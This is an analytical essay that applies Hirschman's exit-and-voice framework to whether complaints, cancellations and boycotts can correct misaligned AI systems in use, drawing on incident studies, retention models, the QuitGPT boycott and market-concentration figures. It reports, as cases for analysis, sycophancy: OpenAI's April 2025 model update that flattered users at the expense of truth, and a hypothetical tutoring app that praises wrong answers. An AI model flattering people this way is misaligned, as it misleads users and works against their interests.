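# Exit and Voice as Feedback for Correcting Misaligned AI Systems in Use

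## Leaving, complaining and the correction of AI systems

When a product or an organisation gets worse, the people who deal with it can leave or complain. The economist Albert O. Hirschman called these reactions exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and argued that either can push an organisation to fix its problems. Companies and governments now use AI systems to answer people, rank them and decide what they receive, and some of these systems work against the people they affect. Whether exit and voice can correct such a system depends heavily on who leaves or complains.

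A subscriber who dislikes a chatbot's answers can cancel and try a rival, and the company loses her monthly fee. A man whose disability payments fall by a third because software recalculated his entitlement can't apply to another benefits agency, and the agency saves money if he gives up his claim. He can appeal, but he may not know that software did the calculation or what it got wrong, and he still has to pay rent while he waits.

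Even subscribers can find it hard to leave. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, many users protested instead of switching. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest that draws on Hirschman, found that ChatGPT had become central to these users' work and study. Some also believed their AI companion existed only on that platform, so moving it elsewhere made no sense to them. Such a subscriber can still withhold a fee, whereas the claimant can withhold nothing that the agency would miss.

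### Hirschman's framework

Hirschman came to the subject while studying development projects in the 1960s, when he saw Nigeria's state railway losing freight to lorries. It was losing even peanuts, a bulky cargo that had to travel some eight hundred miles from the north to the ports and should have suited rail. Hirschman concluded that competition from lorries had made the railway less likely to improve, contrary to the standard expectation. The shippers who cared most about good service left first, and they were the ones who would have complained most if they had been forced to stay. Their exit removed the strongest complaints, and the lost revenue put little pressure on the railway because the state covered its losses, so the service stayed poor.

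In this framework, exit means leaving a product, service or organisation, with or without switching to a rival. Voice is any attempt to change an objectionable state of affairs instead of escaping it, and Hirschman said it could range "from faint grumbling to violent protest". Appeals, bad reviews, strikes and lawsuits are all voice. In a later article, *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman called exit and voice "activist" reactions, which leaves room for people who stay and say nothing. Their silence matters a good deal for AI systems, because a claimant who has given up looks the same in a deployer's records as one who is content.

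Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. Hirschman thought it useful because it can keep the most demanding members around long enough to complain. Later critics pointed out that loyal people sometimes keep quiet. Hirschman also looked at how firms react to losing customers, and at the "lazy monopoly" that welcomes the departure of its most troublesome customers.

Hirschman wrote about organisations that slip below a standard they used to meet, where people notice the drop. But an AI system can be wrong from its first day in use, in which case the people it affects have no earlier, better performance to compare it with.

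### Who can cancel, and who bears the harm

A railway passenger buys the ticket, rides the train and suffers the delay. With AI systems, different people often buy the system, use it and suffer from its faults, so this section distinguishes four roles. The provider is the company that builds and supplies the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a benefits agency or an insurer. The user operates the system or talks to it. The decision subject is the person the system makes a decision about, and may never see the system. The first two are also legal terms, which *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) takes from Article 3 of the EU's AI Act. Under that article, someone who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer.

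An automated passport gate shows the split. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025), a paper on impact assessments, identifies the immigration officer who oversees the gate as the user and the passenger as the person subject to it. The border agency would then be the deployer, and whoever sold it the software would be the provider. If the gate keeps rejecting a passenger's face, neither the passenger nor the officer has a contract to cancel, though the officer may see the same failure every day.

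The chatbot subscriber is both user and paying customer, whereas the benefit claimant is only subject to the software's decisions, and only the agency that cut his payments can drop it. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) describes contesting a decision as especially hard where decision-makers have no incentive to speak up for the people affected. Fear, a sense of obligation or mistrust of human institutions can also lead people to accept an AI decision too readily, which is one reason they may stay without complaining.

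Many online platforms earn their money from advertisers, so their users are not necessarily their customers. *Effective Voice* (2020), an essay on online communities, points out that a company may even gain when someone leaves one of its platform's communities in disgust, because the departure makes its advertising profile of that person more accurate.

Studies of published AI incidents give a rough idea of how often harm falls on people who are not the customer. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents involving generative AI and found that most harmed people who had not interacted with the system. Much of this was deliberate misuse, especially deepfakes, where the system did what its user wanted. Li and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of 639 incidents, covering AI of all kinds, found that most harm fell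 on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI itself.

The findings of *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) fall in between. Among 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, users were harmed in 35% and the public in 39%, with some incidents counted under both. The paper defines the public as people harmed during ordinary civic activities they cannot opt out of, such as crossing a border or applying to a government office, which is close to the claimant's situation. Where users were harmed, the developer and the deployer were often the same company, the arrangement closest to Hirschman's shopper dealing with a firm.

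All of these figures depend on what journalists choose to report, so they are not reliable as rates. A wrongly reduced payment, for example, is much less likely to make the news than a fake video of an actor. The figures still show that harm to people with nothing to cancel is common.

### Misaligned with what?

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare members of Congress with a database it had built of public arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched 28 members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommends for such a high-risk task. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) uses the dispute to show that the two sides were applying different standards of safety. By Amazon's standard, the service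 worked as its designers and their contract partners intended. The ACLU's standard was that police should not rely on a system whose mistakes someone has to correct afterwards, and more testing would not have settled that disagreement.

The word "misaligned" is also unclear until someone names a standard. A system in use is misaligned when it pursues something other than what it should, and the standard for what it should pursue may be the deployer's aim, the law, or the interests of the people affected. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. "Pursues" doesn't imply that the system has intentions, so a fixed formula in a payments program can be misaligned just as a large language model can.

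Suppose an agency buys software to find overpayments, and the software flags thousands of people whom the agency had paid correctly. The software isn't doing what the agency bought it to do, and the agency wastes staff time and loses appeals as a result. The agency has its own reasons to want the fault fixed, so telling it about the fault may be enough.

Now suppose the agency mainly wants to spend less. The same software, with the same errors, lowers spending because many people who wrongly lose money never appeal. The system now serves its deployer's aim while breaking the law or hurting the people it decides about. A detailed complaint gives this agency little information it needs, and each claimant who gives up saves it money. Information may be enough to fix the first situation, but this one requires pressure, meaning something that makes carrying on worse for the agency than stopping.

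Outsiders may be unable to tell the two cases apart for a long time, and an agency will nearly always describe its own case as the first. The best test is probably whether the agency fixes the software after it has clearly learned of the fault. If it doesn't, it is either unwilling or unable to.

Company filings offer some indirect evidence that the distinction matters. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must make to investors. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, including disinformation and damage to the news media. In one incident in the second group, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, which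 severely harmed the outlets but mattered very little to Google's shareholders.

Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that companies tend to disclose a harm in their filings once it threatens their own finances. They could see disclosures but not costs, so some companies may have known of a financial risk and left it out. A company can also fix a problem without telling investors. Still, the repairs the study describes fit the pattern. Users had been free to complain about Facebook's face recognition for years, for example, but Meta shut it down eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement.

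### Six conditions

People who trust customer feedback to keep AI systems in order seldom write out the argument. For dissatisfied people to correct a system, six things must all be true.

| Condition | What it concerns | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices the fault | Information | The person does not know that software made the decision |
| Someone acts, by leaving or complaining | Information and pressure | Acting takes time, money or courage that the person lacks |
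| The act reaches the provider or deployer | Information | The complaint stops at a call centre |
| The act shows what is wrong | Information | A cancellation arrives with no reason attached |
| Ignoring it is costly | Pressure | The person brings in no revenue and has few allies |
| The system can be changed, and is | Authority | The office that understands the fault does not control the software |

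Authority gets less attention than the other two. A deployer may rent a system that only the provider can change, and the provider may change it without telling the deployer. In a large agency, the official who reads complaints and the official who approves software changes may never meet.

All six conditions have to hold, so correction can be unreliable even if each condition is fairly reliable. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the rest, all six would hold about 26% of the time (0.8 to the sixth power). In practice the conditions are not independent, since a newspaper scandal can fix several at once. The arithmetic still explains how a deployer can have a working complaints line, a published contact address and a responsive technical team, and yet run a system that nobody corrects.

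In April 2025, a simple fault in ChatGPT went through every step from users noticing it to OpenAI correcting it. OpenAI had updated the underlying model, and the new version was extremely sycophantic, meaning that it tended to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. Users noticed the flattery in their own conversations and posted about it. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) recounts that enough of them posted about the same problem for OpenAI to notice, although no formal system for collecting such reports existed. The problem was clear from the screenshots because they contained the faulty text. Ignoring the posts would have been costly for OpenAI, which sells subscriptions and has rivals that users can easily switch to. OpenAI also had full authority over the model, and it restored the earlier version within days.

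*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* argues that that fault came to light because it was serious and widespread. The paper proposes a standing channel where people can report harm from a particular system, so that someone can spot patterns across the reports.

Suppose benefits software reads a single payment of back pay as regular monthly income. Each claimant sees only a lower figure on a letter, and many will assume it is right. Those who complain reach a local office, where a clerk may restore the money. This is redress, which fixes one person's case. Correction would mean changing the software so that the fault stops for everyone, and the clerk has no power to do that. An agency could repay every person who appeals, leave the software unchanged and report that its complaints procedure works well. In several real welfare systems, some of which used plain automation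 with no learned model, warnings went unheeded for years.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or govern AI. Institutions defended themselves in six ways: they denied responsibility, denied or played down the harm, restricted people's means of contesting, defended the algorithm, avoided scrutiny, and made tactical concessions or delayed. Most of these responses are possible only after a complaint has reached the institution, so in such cases the people complaining lacked pressure or authority. Some contests succeeded. British students, for example, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their A-level exams. Others succeeded only formally. Clearview AI, a face recognition company, has not complied with European privacy fines and has had little to fear from them,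 because it has no establishment or assets in the EU.

Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their sample leans towards complaints that had already passed the early stages, and it could not have included a fault that nobody noticed. Even these complaints often had only partial or reversible success. In their larger collection, Richards and colleagues similarly found that having an identifiable company to blame was not associated with better accountability.

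### Exit and voice as a problem of AI safety

Dobbe and colleagues brought Hirschman's concepts of exit and voice into AI safety research. Their argument starts from the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better than the other but it matters a great deal which one is chosen. They hold that each stage of building an AI system contains such a choice and that developers should not make it alone. In design, the choice is how much domain knowledge to build into the model and how much to let it learn from the data. In training, it is between checking that the system meets its specification and checking how it behaves in the world. In deployment, it is between exit and voice, and it depends on what users can do if the earlier checks have failed.

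Under exit, they ask whether users can fully withdraw from the product, whether withdrawing carries any risk, whether competing products exist, and what assurances users have about their data afterwards. Under voice, they ask more demanding questions: whether users can make proposals that turn a concern into a matter of public interest, whether they have clear channels and regular chances to use them, and whether anyone considers and tests the most frequent proposals and keeps users informed.

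The balance between exit and voice indicates what kind of relationship the system creates with its users. More exit implies a market, in which the user is a consumer, while more voice implies politics, in which the user is a citizen with a right to dissent. For Rekognition, the market view would point to private contracts and certification, and the political view to treating the service as a public utility whose accreditation puts people's legal protections first. Dobbe and colleagues want to keep both routes open, so that anyone can leave but enough people choose to stay because they trust that someone will listen to them.

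Rekognition also exposes a weakness in the questions, which are about "users". When a police force runs face recognition, the user is an officer, and the person whose face the software matches is a decision subject who never signed up to use it. The paper says that vulnerable groups might have a way to opt out, but its checklist would let an operator report excellent exit and voice by considering only the police. In a revision under the same title, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) widened the questions to "stakeholders", meaning everyone a system affects, directly or indirectly. They also asked developers to state from the start whom the system is meant to serve.

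The revision adds that the public's growing dependence on social media platforms strengthens the need for voice, since leaving has become difficult or unlikely. Dependence surely does strengthen that need, but it also removes the threat of departure, which is one reason an operator listens. Neither version of the checklist covers what an operator stands to lose by ignoring a proposal.

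## What a departure tells a provider

For a company that depends on subscriptions, losing customers is the most direct cost of ignoring a fault. But a cancellation provides very little information about the fault that caused it.

Suppose 40,000 more people cancel a chatbot subscription in March than in February. Some may have left because the model agrees with whatever they tell it. Others may have left because the price rose, they finished their coursework, or they wanted to try a rival's new feature. The number of cancellations doesn't distinguish between these reasons, and new sign-ups can hide the departures in the total number of users. When OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT in spring 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million new users in a single hour, according to Fortune (2025). If a serious fault had driven away 50,000 people that day, the number of users would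 still have risen sharply.

Providers have better tools than a count of departures. They can ask departing customers why they are leaving, or look at what those customers were doing before they left. They can also give a new model to a small random share of users and see whether fewer of them come back than other users. This trial rules out price and fashion as explanations, since both affect the two groups equally. The provider still has to work out what people disliked, and the trial can't detect a fault that the old and new models share. It will also mislead the provider if users like a trait that harms them.

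### How much loss it takes

Hirschman's reaction function relates how much business a firm loses after its quality drops to how much quality it then restores. A small loss produces no response, because managers overlook it or put it down to chance. A moderate loss alarms them while the firm still has money to act, and the firm recovers. A large loss uses up the firm's money so fast that it collapses before repairs can take effect.

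Hirschman concluded that a firm does best with a mixture of alert and inert customers. If no customers were alert enough to notice a decline and leave, the managers would never find out about it. But if every customer left, an ordinary lapse could ruin a firm that would have fixed the problem. The inert customers keep paying, which gives the firm the time and money to fix it.

Suppose an AI service has 10 million subscribers, its managers ignore any monthly loss below 2%, and it goes out of business if it loses more than 30% at once. A fault that drives out 100,000 subscribers then changes nothing, one that drives out a million gets fixed, and one that drives out five million closes the company. Outside funding probably raises both thresholds. A company with patient investors can survive a loss that would close a corner shop, but it can also ignore losses, as the Nigerian railway did.

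Departures also depend on which faults the alert customers can notice. A programmer quickly spots code that doesn't run, but hardly anyone would notice that a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to people who write poor English, because each user sees only their own answers. That fault could affect far more than 2% of subscribers and cause almost none of them to leave.

### When every provider has the same fault

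Hirschman noticed that competition can hide a fault completely if all the competitors have it. For example, suppose three AI providers have 100 million users each, and a fault shared by their models drives 5 million people away from each provider every month. The people who leave don't know that the other two providers are no better, so they switch to them in equal numbers. Each provider loses 5 million users and gains 2.5 million from each rival, so its user count stays flat even though 15 million people switch providers every month.

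A provider that looked only at its cancellations would see 5 million of them but have nothing to compare them with. Its rivals lose customers at the same rate, so 5% a month looks like normal turnover for the industry.

Now suppose only the first provider has the fault. It loses 5 million users in a month and gains none back, so it drops to 95 million while its two rivals rise to 102.5 million each. Its managers can see that something is wrong with their own product, and they can compare it with two that work. The extreme sycophancy in ChatGPT in April 2025 was this kind of fault. It was confined to one version of one company's model, and OpenAI could restore the previous version.

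Each provider still has a strong incentive to fix the shared fault. If one of the three repaired its model, it would stop losing 5 million users a month and keep gaining 5 million from the other two. But the providers lack the information to do this, because they need to know what to fix and flat user counts don't show that anything is wrong. Hirschman also worried that while customers are busy trying one firm after another, they aren't joining together to complain, which suits all the firms.

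The leading AI companies train their models in similar ways, so the models are likely to share some faults. If all the leading assistants flatter their users to a similar degree, someone who leaves one over flattery will end up with another that flatters, and no provider's figures will show the problem.

People can also leave without switching to another provider, and these departures do show up in user counts. If 1 million of each provider's 5 million leavers gave up chatbots altogether, every provider would shrink by 1 million users a month. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) calls for roughly this kind of exit. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, objects that the leading labs are all taking dangerous risks without public consent and have no serious plan for managing them, a problem that switching labs would not address. However, boycotting the whole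 technology is much harder than changing apps, and the companies could easily mistake a modest decline for a market that had stopped growing.

### What departures do to the training data

Many AI systems learn from their users' data, so when people leave, the next version learns from those who remain. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) models this process mathematically. Its opening example is a speech recogniser that makes more errors with minority accents.

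The model runs in rounds. In each round the current system gives group *k* an average error *R*, and a fraction *ν(R)* of the group stays, where *ν* falls as the error rises. A fixed number of newcomers, *b*, also joins the group. Its size in the next round is therefore

new size = old size × *ν(R)* + *b*

The provider then retrains the system to minimize the average error over its current users. A small group has little effect on that average, so it gets worse service. More of its members leave, so it has even less effect on the next retraining.

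In one example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the right answer is −1 for everyone in the first group and +1 for everyone in the second, but the system has to give everybody the same answer. The error is the squared distance from the right answer. If the groups are the same size, the best answer is 0, and both groups have an error of 1. They set the fraction of users who stay at *e* to the power of minus the error, so 37% of each group stays.

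Now suppose that, by chance, the second group makes up 55% of users. The best average answer moves to 0.1. The second group's error falls to 0.81 and 44% of its members stay, while the first group's error rises to 1.21 and only 30% stay. If equal numbers of newcomers join each group, the imbalance is slightly larger in the next round, and it keeps growing until the system in effect serves only one group. This happens even though the system started out fair and nobody meant it to favor one group. In a simulation of a slightly more realistic task, where the groups also began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, in most runs one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds.

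The result depends on strong assumptions. Users decide independently whether to stay, judging only by their own errors, and nobody complains. Newcomers keep arriving at the same rate however bad the system's reputation gets. The provider trains only on current users and discards what it learned from earlier ones. Improving the system for one group must also make it worse for the other. A chatbot trained mostly on web text and books wouldn't get worse at a dialect just because its speakers had cancelled. The effect would probably be limited to what the provider learns from users' conversations and ratings.

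Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy called distributionally robust optimisation. The provider trains the system for the worst mixture of users reasonably close to the one it observes. In practice, the provider ignores examples where the error is below some threshold and gives extra weight to the largest errors. It doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only roughly how small the smallest group might be.

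Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on an autocomplete tool for tweets written in African-American English and Standard American English. Paid participants retyped tweets with the tool's help and then answered whether they would keep using it. The researchers used 1,000 responses to simulate what would happen over time. The method raised the share of African-American English users who would stay from 0.7 to 0.85 and left the other group slightly worse off. The result is encouraging, but no one in the experiment left a service, and the researchers assigned the dialects, so participants were not necessarily typing in their own. The researchers also consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions, and they warn that people who deliberately feed a system junk can look just like a badly served minority.

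Ordinary fairness rules may not stop the spiral either. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, studied rules that require, for example, equal approval rates or equal rates of a certain kind of error across groups. Under several common rules, a disadvantaged group could still shrink until it almost vanished from the data. To prevent this, the rule has to equalise whatever makes people leave, which might be rejection for loan applicants and misrecognition for users of a voice system. A provider therefore can't choose the right rule without knowing why people are leaving, which it can't learn by counting departures.

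All of this assumes a single service. Leaving looks much better when there are several. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups of users that move towards whichever service works best for them, while each service retrains on the users it has. In the model, the only stable outcomes are those where each group settles with one service, and users end up better served than with a single provider. For example, if an old social media platform is bad at guessing what young people like, they can move to a new one that learns their tastes from them.

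Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier result in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* by changing two things. Their users sometimes choose by habit or brand loyalty, regardless of quality, and the researchers judged each service by how well it would perform for the whole population, including people who don't use it. When users follow habit at least half the time, a service can end up serving its regulars perfectly and everyone else arbitrarily badly, even when a model that serves everyone well is possible. The researchers call this the overspecialization trap. The service gets no data from the people it serves badly, because they don't use it, so it can't learn to serve them better.

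The two findings are compatible. A person who leaves may well find a service that suits her, while the one she left may keep getting worse for people like her. Leaving then solves her problem but doesn't correct the system, which is bad for anyone whose employer or school chose that system for them.

Other work looks for ways to keep learning from users who have left. Shekhtman (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, found that services which retrain only on current users can swing back and forth indefinitely, whereas remembering past users can make them settle, at least for certain ways of measuring error. Narang and colleagues let a service query its rivals' models and train on the answers, so that it learns something about people who chose a rival. This works if the rivals are informative enough, for instance if most of them perform well across the whole population. It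 wouldn't help with a fault that all the providers share, since the service would relearn it from its rivals.

### Departures that cost the company little

Seth Frey and Nathan Schneider argue in *Effective Voice* that online platforms can absorb departures that would have hurt an ordinary firm. Users can leave a group on a social media platform with one click and start a rival group with a few more, but the new group is usually on the same platform, so the company keeps them. Platforms therefore "tame the business consequences of user exit", they write. People have more communities to choose from than ever, but a few large companies own the platforms that host them.

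AI providers can absorb departures in some similar ways. A subscriber who cancels her paid plan but keeps using the free version still counts as a user. If she stops using the chatbot altogether, she may still use the same model in her bank's app or her office software, because providers also sell their models to other businesses. And when a free user leaves, the provider loses a user but no longer pays for the computing power to answer her.

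### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

Users who leave as part of a boycott give a reason, which departing users normally don't do. Hirschman placed boycotts on the border between exit and voice, since participants leave to bring about a change and promise to return if it happens. In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT organised a boycott of ChatGPT.

The campaign began with a political grievance. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to public records showing that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a fundraising group that supports President Trump. At that stage organisers reported 17,000 pledges to cancel, and OpenAI had not publicly responded.

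Another campaign was running at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that in February the business commentator Scott Galloway asked people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from ten technology companies, including OpenAI, because of their influence over the economy and the president. Anyone who dropped ChatGPT for that reason may have had no complaint about its answers. Galloway's campaign site, Resist and Unsubscribe, later recommended QuitGPT to people who wanted to take only one action.

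At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI. The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, had just collapsed over Anthropic's concerns about mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower for the following days. On Saturday 28 February, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, and one-star reviews rose 775%. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time.

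Those are large percentages of fairly small numbers. By Sunday, ChatGPT's daily app users in the US were only 2% below the previous week's level. Visits to its website were down 17%, but Lee's comparison date is a Monday, so an ordinary weekend dip may explain part of the drop. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times the size of Claude's.

The campaign's numbers are hard to interpret because they are totals that combine different actions. *'Cancel ChatGPT': AI boycott surges after OpenAI-Pentagon military deal* (Farrant, 2026) reported the campaign's claim that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action", which could mean cancelling, signing up or just sharing a post. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* gave a later total of 2.5 million, counted in much the same way, against more than 900 million weekly users. Even if all 2.5 million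 had left, they would have been under 0.3% of weekly users.

Estimates of cancellations differ widely. According to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, the campaign's website put the number of cancelled paid subscriptions at 1.5 million. A few months later, in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused just over 200,000, while 4.5 million people had joined through social media and a petition. The lower figure is more believable because the organisers had an incentive to give a high one, though the nonprofit that published the interview had not verified that estimate. If all 200,000 had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost about $4 million a month. Under Hirschman's reaction function, that revenue loss alone is probably too small to cause a response.

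Yet OpenAI responded quickly. On Monday 2 March, Altman told employees that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the deal and that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman had approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and that the two sides had agreed on new wording but had not yet formally signed it. The wording ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers, which the original contract had not mentioned.

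It's doubtful that the cancellations caused this. Axios attributed the change to "widespread backlash" without singling out lost customers. Thousands of people were questioning Altman directly on X, and critics were publicly attacking the contract's wording. The QuitGPT organisers themselves gave part of the credit to pressure from OpenAI's employees. All of this happened over the same three days, so nobody outside the company can separate the effects.

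The content of the response is more revealing, because OpenAI could not have learned from a count of uninstalls that its contract failed to cover data bought from brokers. It must have learned that from people who had read the wording and objected to it. The departures may have made those objections harder to ignore, especially because Claude was at the top of Apple's US app chart and its maker was known for refusing on the same issue. This was close to the case where only one provider has the fault, and the timing of the uninstalls left little doubt about what had caused them.

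OpenAI had also been selective about which demands it met. Executives' political donations had started the campaign, and months later, in the interview, the organisers were still demanding an end to them. They also wanted OpenAI to refuse to supply lethal autonomous weapons, and they promised to continue the boycott until it had met all their demands. The boycott was still going in June, when Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* covered it amid reports that OpenAI was preparing to go public.

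The campaign objected to a contract and some donations, and no one was asking OpenAI to change how ChatGPT behaves. A company can reword a contract over a weekend, but retraining a model to remove a fault is harder. A boycott over such a fault would also first need many people to notice it and agree on what it was.

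## Switching costs and concentration in the AI market

A switching cost is everything a person or organisation loses or must spend to move to an alternative, including time and the risk that the new service is worse. Anyone who joined the ChatGPT boycott could install a rival chatbot within minutes, but someone who has used one assistant for years loses more by leaving, and an organisation that has built its work around a model may need months to replace it.

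Switching costs determine how bad a fault must get before anyone leaves over it. Suppose moving to another assistant would take a subscriber a weekend, which she values at $200, and a fault in her current one wastes about $5 of her time a month. Over two years the fault costs her $120, so she stays. If the fault got 50 percent worse, it would cost her $180 and she would still stay, and the provider would see nothing unusual in its cancellations.

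### What people lose by leaving

For a regular user, part of the cost of switching assistants is relearning how to phrase requests and which answers to check. Her current assistant may also hold her files and memories of earlier conversations. She can usually copy the files, but a new assistant won't have the context from those conversations, such as which of the plans in her files she has already rejected. Some users are also attached to an assistant's persona, its apparent character and way of talking, as were many of those who protested the loss of GPT-4o.

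Organisations have further switching costs. A contract may run for years, with a penalty for ending it early. To switch models, a company that has connected one to its customer records and payroll has to rebuild and test those connections. Staff also need retraining. A benefits agency with 3,000 caseworkers who each need two days of training would lose 6,000 working days.

Agents are now raising switching costs for ordinary consumers too. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, and some can read a user's email and pay for things through accounts she has connected. To replace one, she has to reconnect every account and rewrite every standing instruction, such as to pay the gas bill unless it exceeds $150. During the move, both agents might pay the same bill, or neither might. She also has to trust an unfamiliar system with her money, and a new agent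 could miss her rent in its first week, whereas a new chatbot's mistakes would probably waste a few minutes.

People may choose an AI assistant because it connects to other software. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026), a Russian report on the chatbot market, notes that people usually choose Google's Gemini because it works well with Google's other services. This integration also makes it harder to switch to another assistant later.

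### How concentrated the market is

Leaving also requires somewhere better to go. Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market, and economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The Hirschman in the name is Albert Hirschman, who devised an early version in the 1940s to study foreign trade. To calculate the index, square each firm's percentage share and add up the results. Four firms with shares of 50, 25, 15 and 10 per cent give

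50² + 25² + 15² + 10² = 2,500 + 625 + 225 + 100 = 3,450

Ten equal firms would give 1,000, and a monopoly gives 10,000. The US merger guidelines of 2023 call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

How concentrated the chatbot market appears depends heavily on whether share is measured by users or by sessions. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had less than half of the market by June 2026. Monavista Daily gives the underlying Sensor Tower estimates of monthly users, which were 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September.

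Cloud computing, which supplies the servers that most AI runs on, is usually measured by spending. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reported estimates from the market research firm Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026, when businesses spent $168 billion on cloud services worldwide. The table shows the index calculated from each set of shares.

| Market | What the shares count | Largest shares | Index |
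| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots, June 2026 | Users | ChatGPT 46.4%, Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% | 3,030 to 3,100 |
| Six chatbots, September 2026 | Sessions | ChatGPT over 81% | At least 6,600 |
| Cloud computing, third quarter of 2026 | Spending | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | About 1,360 |

Most of the gap between the two chatbot figures probably comes from heavy users. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each, but adds about 300 sessions to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. The session count may also miss Gemini use inside Google's other products. Sessions are arguably the better measure of exit, since people can try a rival without leaving.

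Business access to models is harder to measure. A company can buy model access from the developer or from a cloud company that resells it, so the same purchase may count as model revenue in one estimate and cloud spending in another. In Synergy's cloud ranking, Anthropic has 2% of the market and OpenAI around 1%, or roughly $3.4 billion and $1.7 billion for the quarter. These are shares of all cloud spending, so they don't show how the two companies compare with Google or other sellers of models.

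Even an accurate national figure for market concentration would reveal little about how easily government agencies can leave the contractors that build their systems. Suppliers compete when an agency invites bids, but the agency then typically keeps one supplier for a given system for years, and that supplier's staff know how the system works. Ten firms could share the national market equally while every agency found it very hard to leave its supplier.

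### The same model behind a different app

Many companies that sell AI products write an interface and hidden instructions, then pass each user's message to a model that another company supplies. A student who quits one tutoring app because it praises wrong answers may therefore install another that runs on the same model. She has escaped the fault if it came from the first app's instructions, but probably not if it came from the model, and she may have no way to find out which model either app uses.

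Market shares for apps can understate how much depends on a few models. If ten tutoring apps each have a tenth of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for apps is 1,000, which looks competitive. But if seven of them use one company's model and three use another's, the index for models is 70² + 30², or 5,800. A fault in the more popular model would reach 70% of students, and moves by students among the seven apps would cancel out, as they do between providers that share a fault.

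App companies can also leave a model provider, and they have more at stake than any one student. A company that designed its app to work with several models can replace a faulty one in a day or so, perhaps without its users noticing. This kind of exit could discipline providers better than consumers do, because a business customer may send millions of requests a month and employ engineers who can describe exactly what went wrong. But it only helps with faults that the business minds. A tutoring company has no reason to switch, for example, if praising wrong answers keeps students subscribed.

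### Signs that people can leave

There is good evidence that at least some customers can still switch providers. Prices for a given level of performance have fallen very quickly, which wouldn't happen if providers could count on keeping their customers. Rivals have also gained on the largest firms. Amazon's share of cloud spending fell from 29% to 26% in a year, according to Haranas, while Anthropic and SpaceX entered the top ten for the first time.

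Open-weight models give people another way to leave an AI provider. Their developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The best of them are only some months behind the best closed models, which is close enough for many jobs. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep a version it trusts even if the developer replaces it. But if the developer fixes a fault, the fault remains in the hospital's copy until someone there installs the new version.

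Many people also use several assistants. They can move one task at a time rather than switch completely, and they can compare answers, which makes faults easier to notice. A person who stops asking ChatGPT about her health but still uses it to write emails has made a partial exit. She still counts as a user, and only a breakdown of usage by topic would show the change. People who use several assistants also make the market look more evenly divided, because estimates of users count them once for each assistant.

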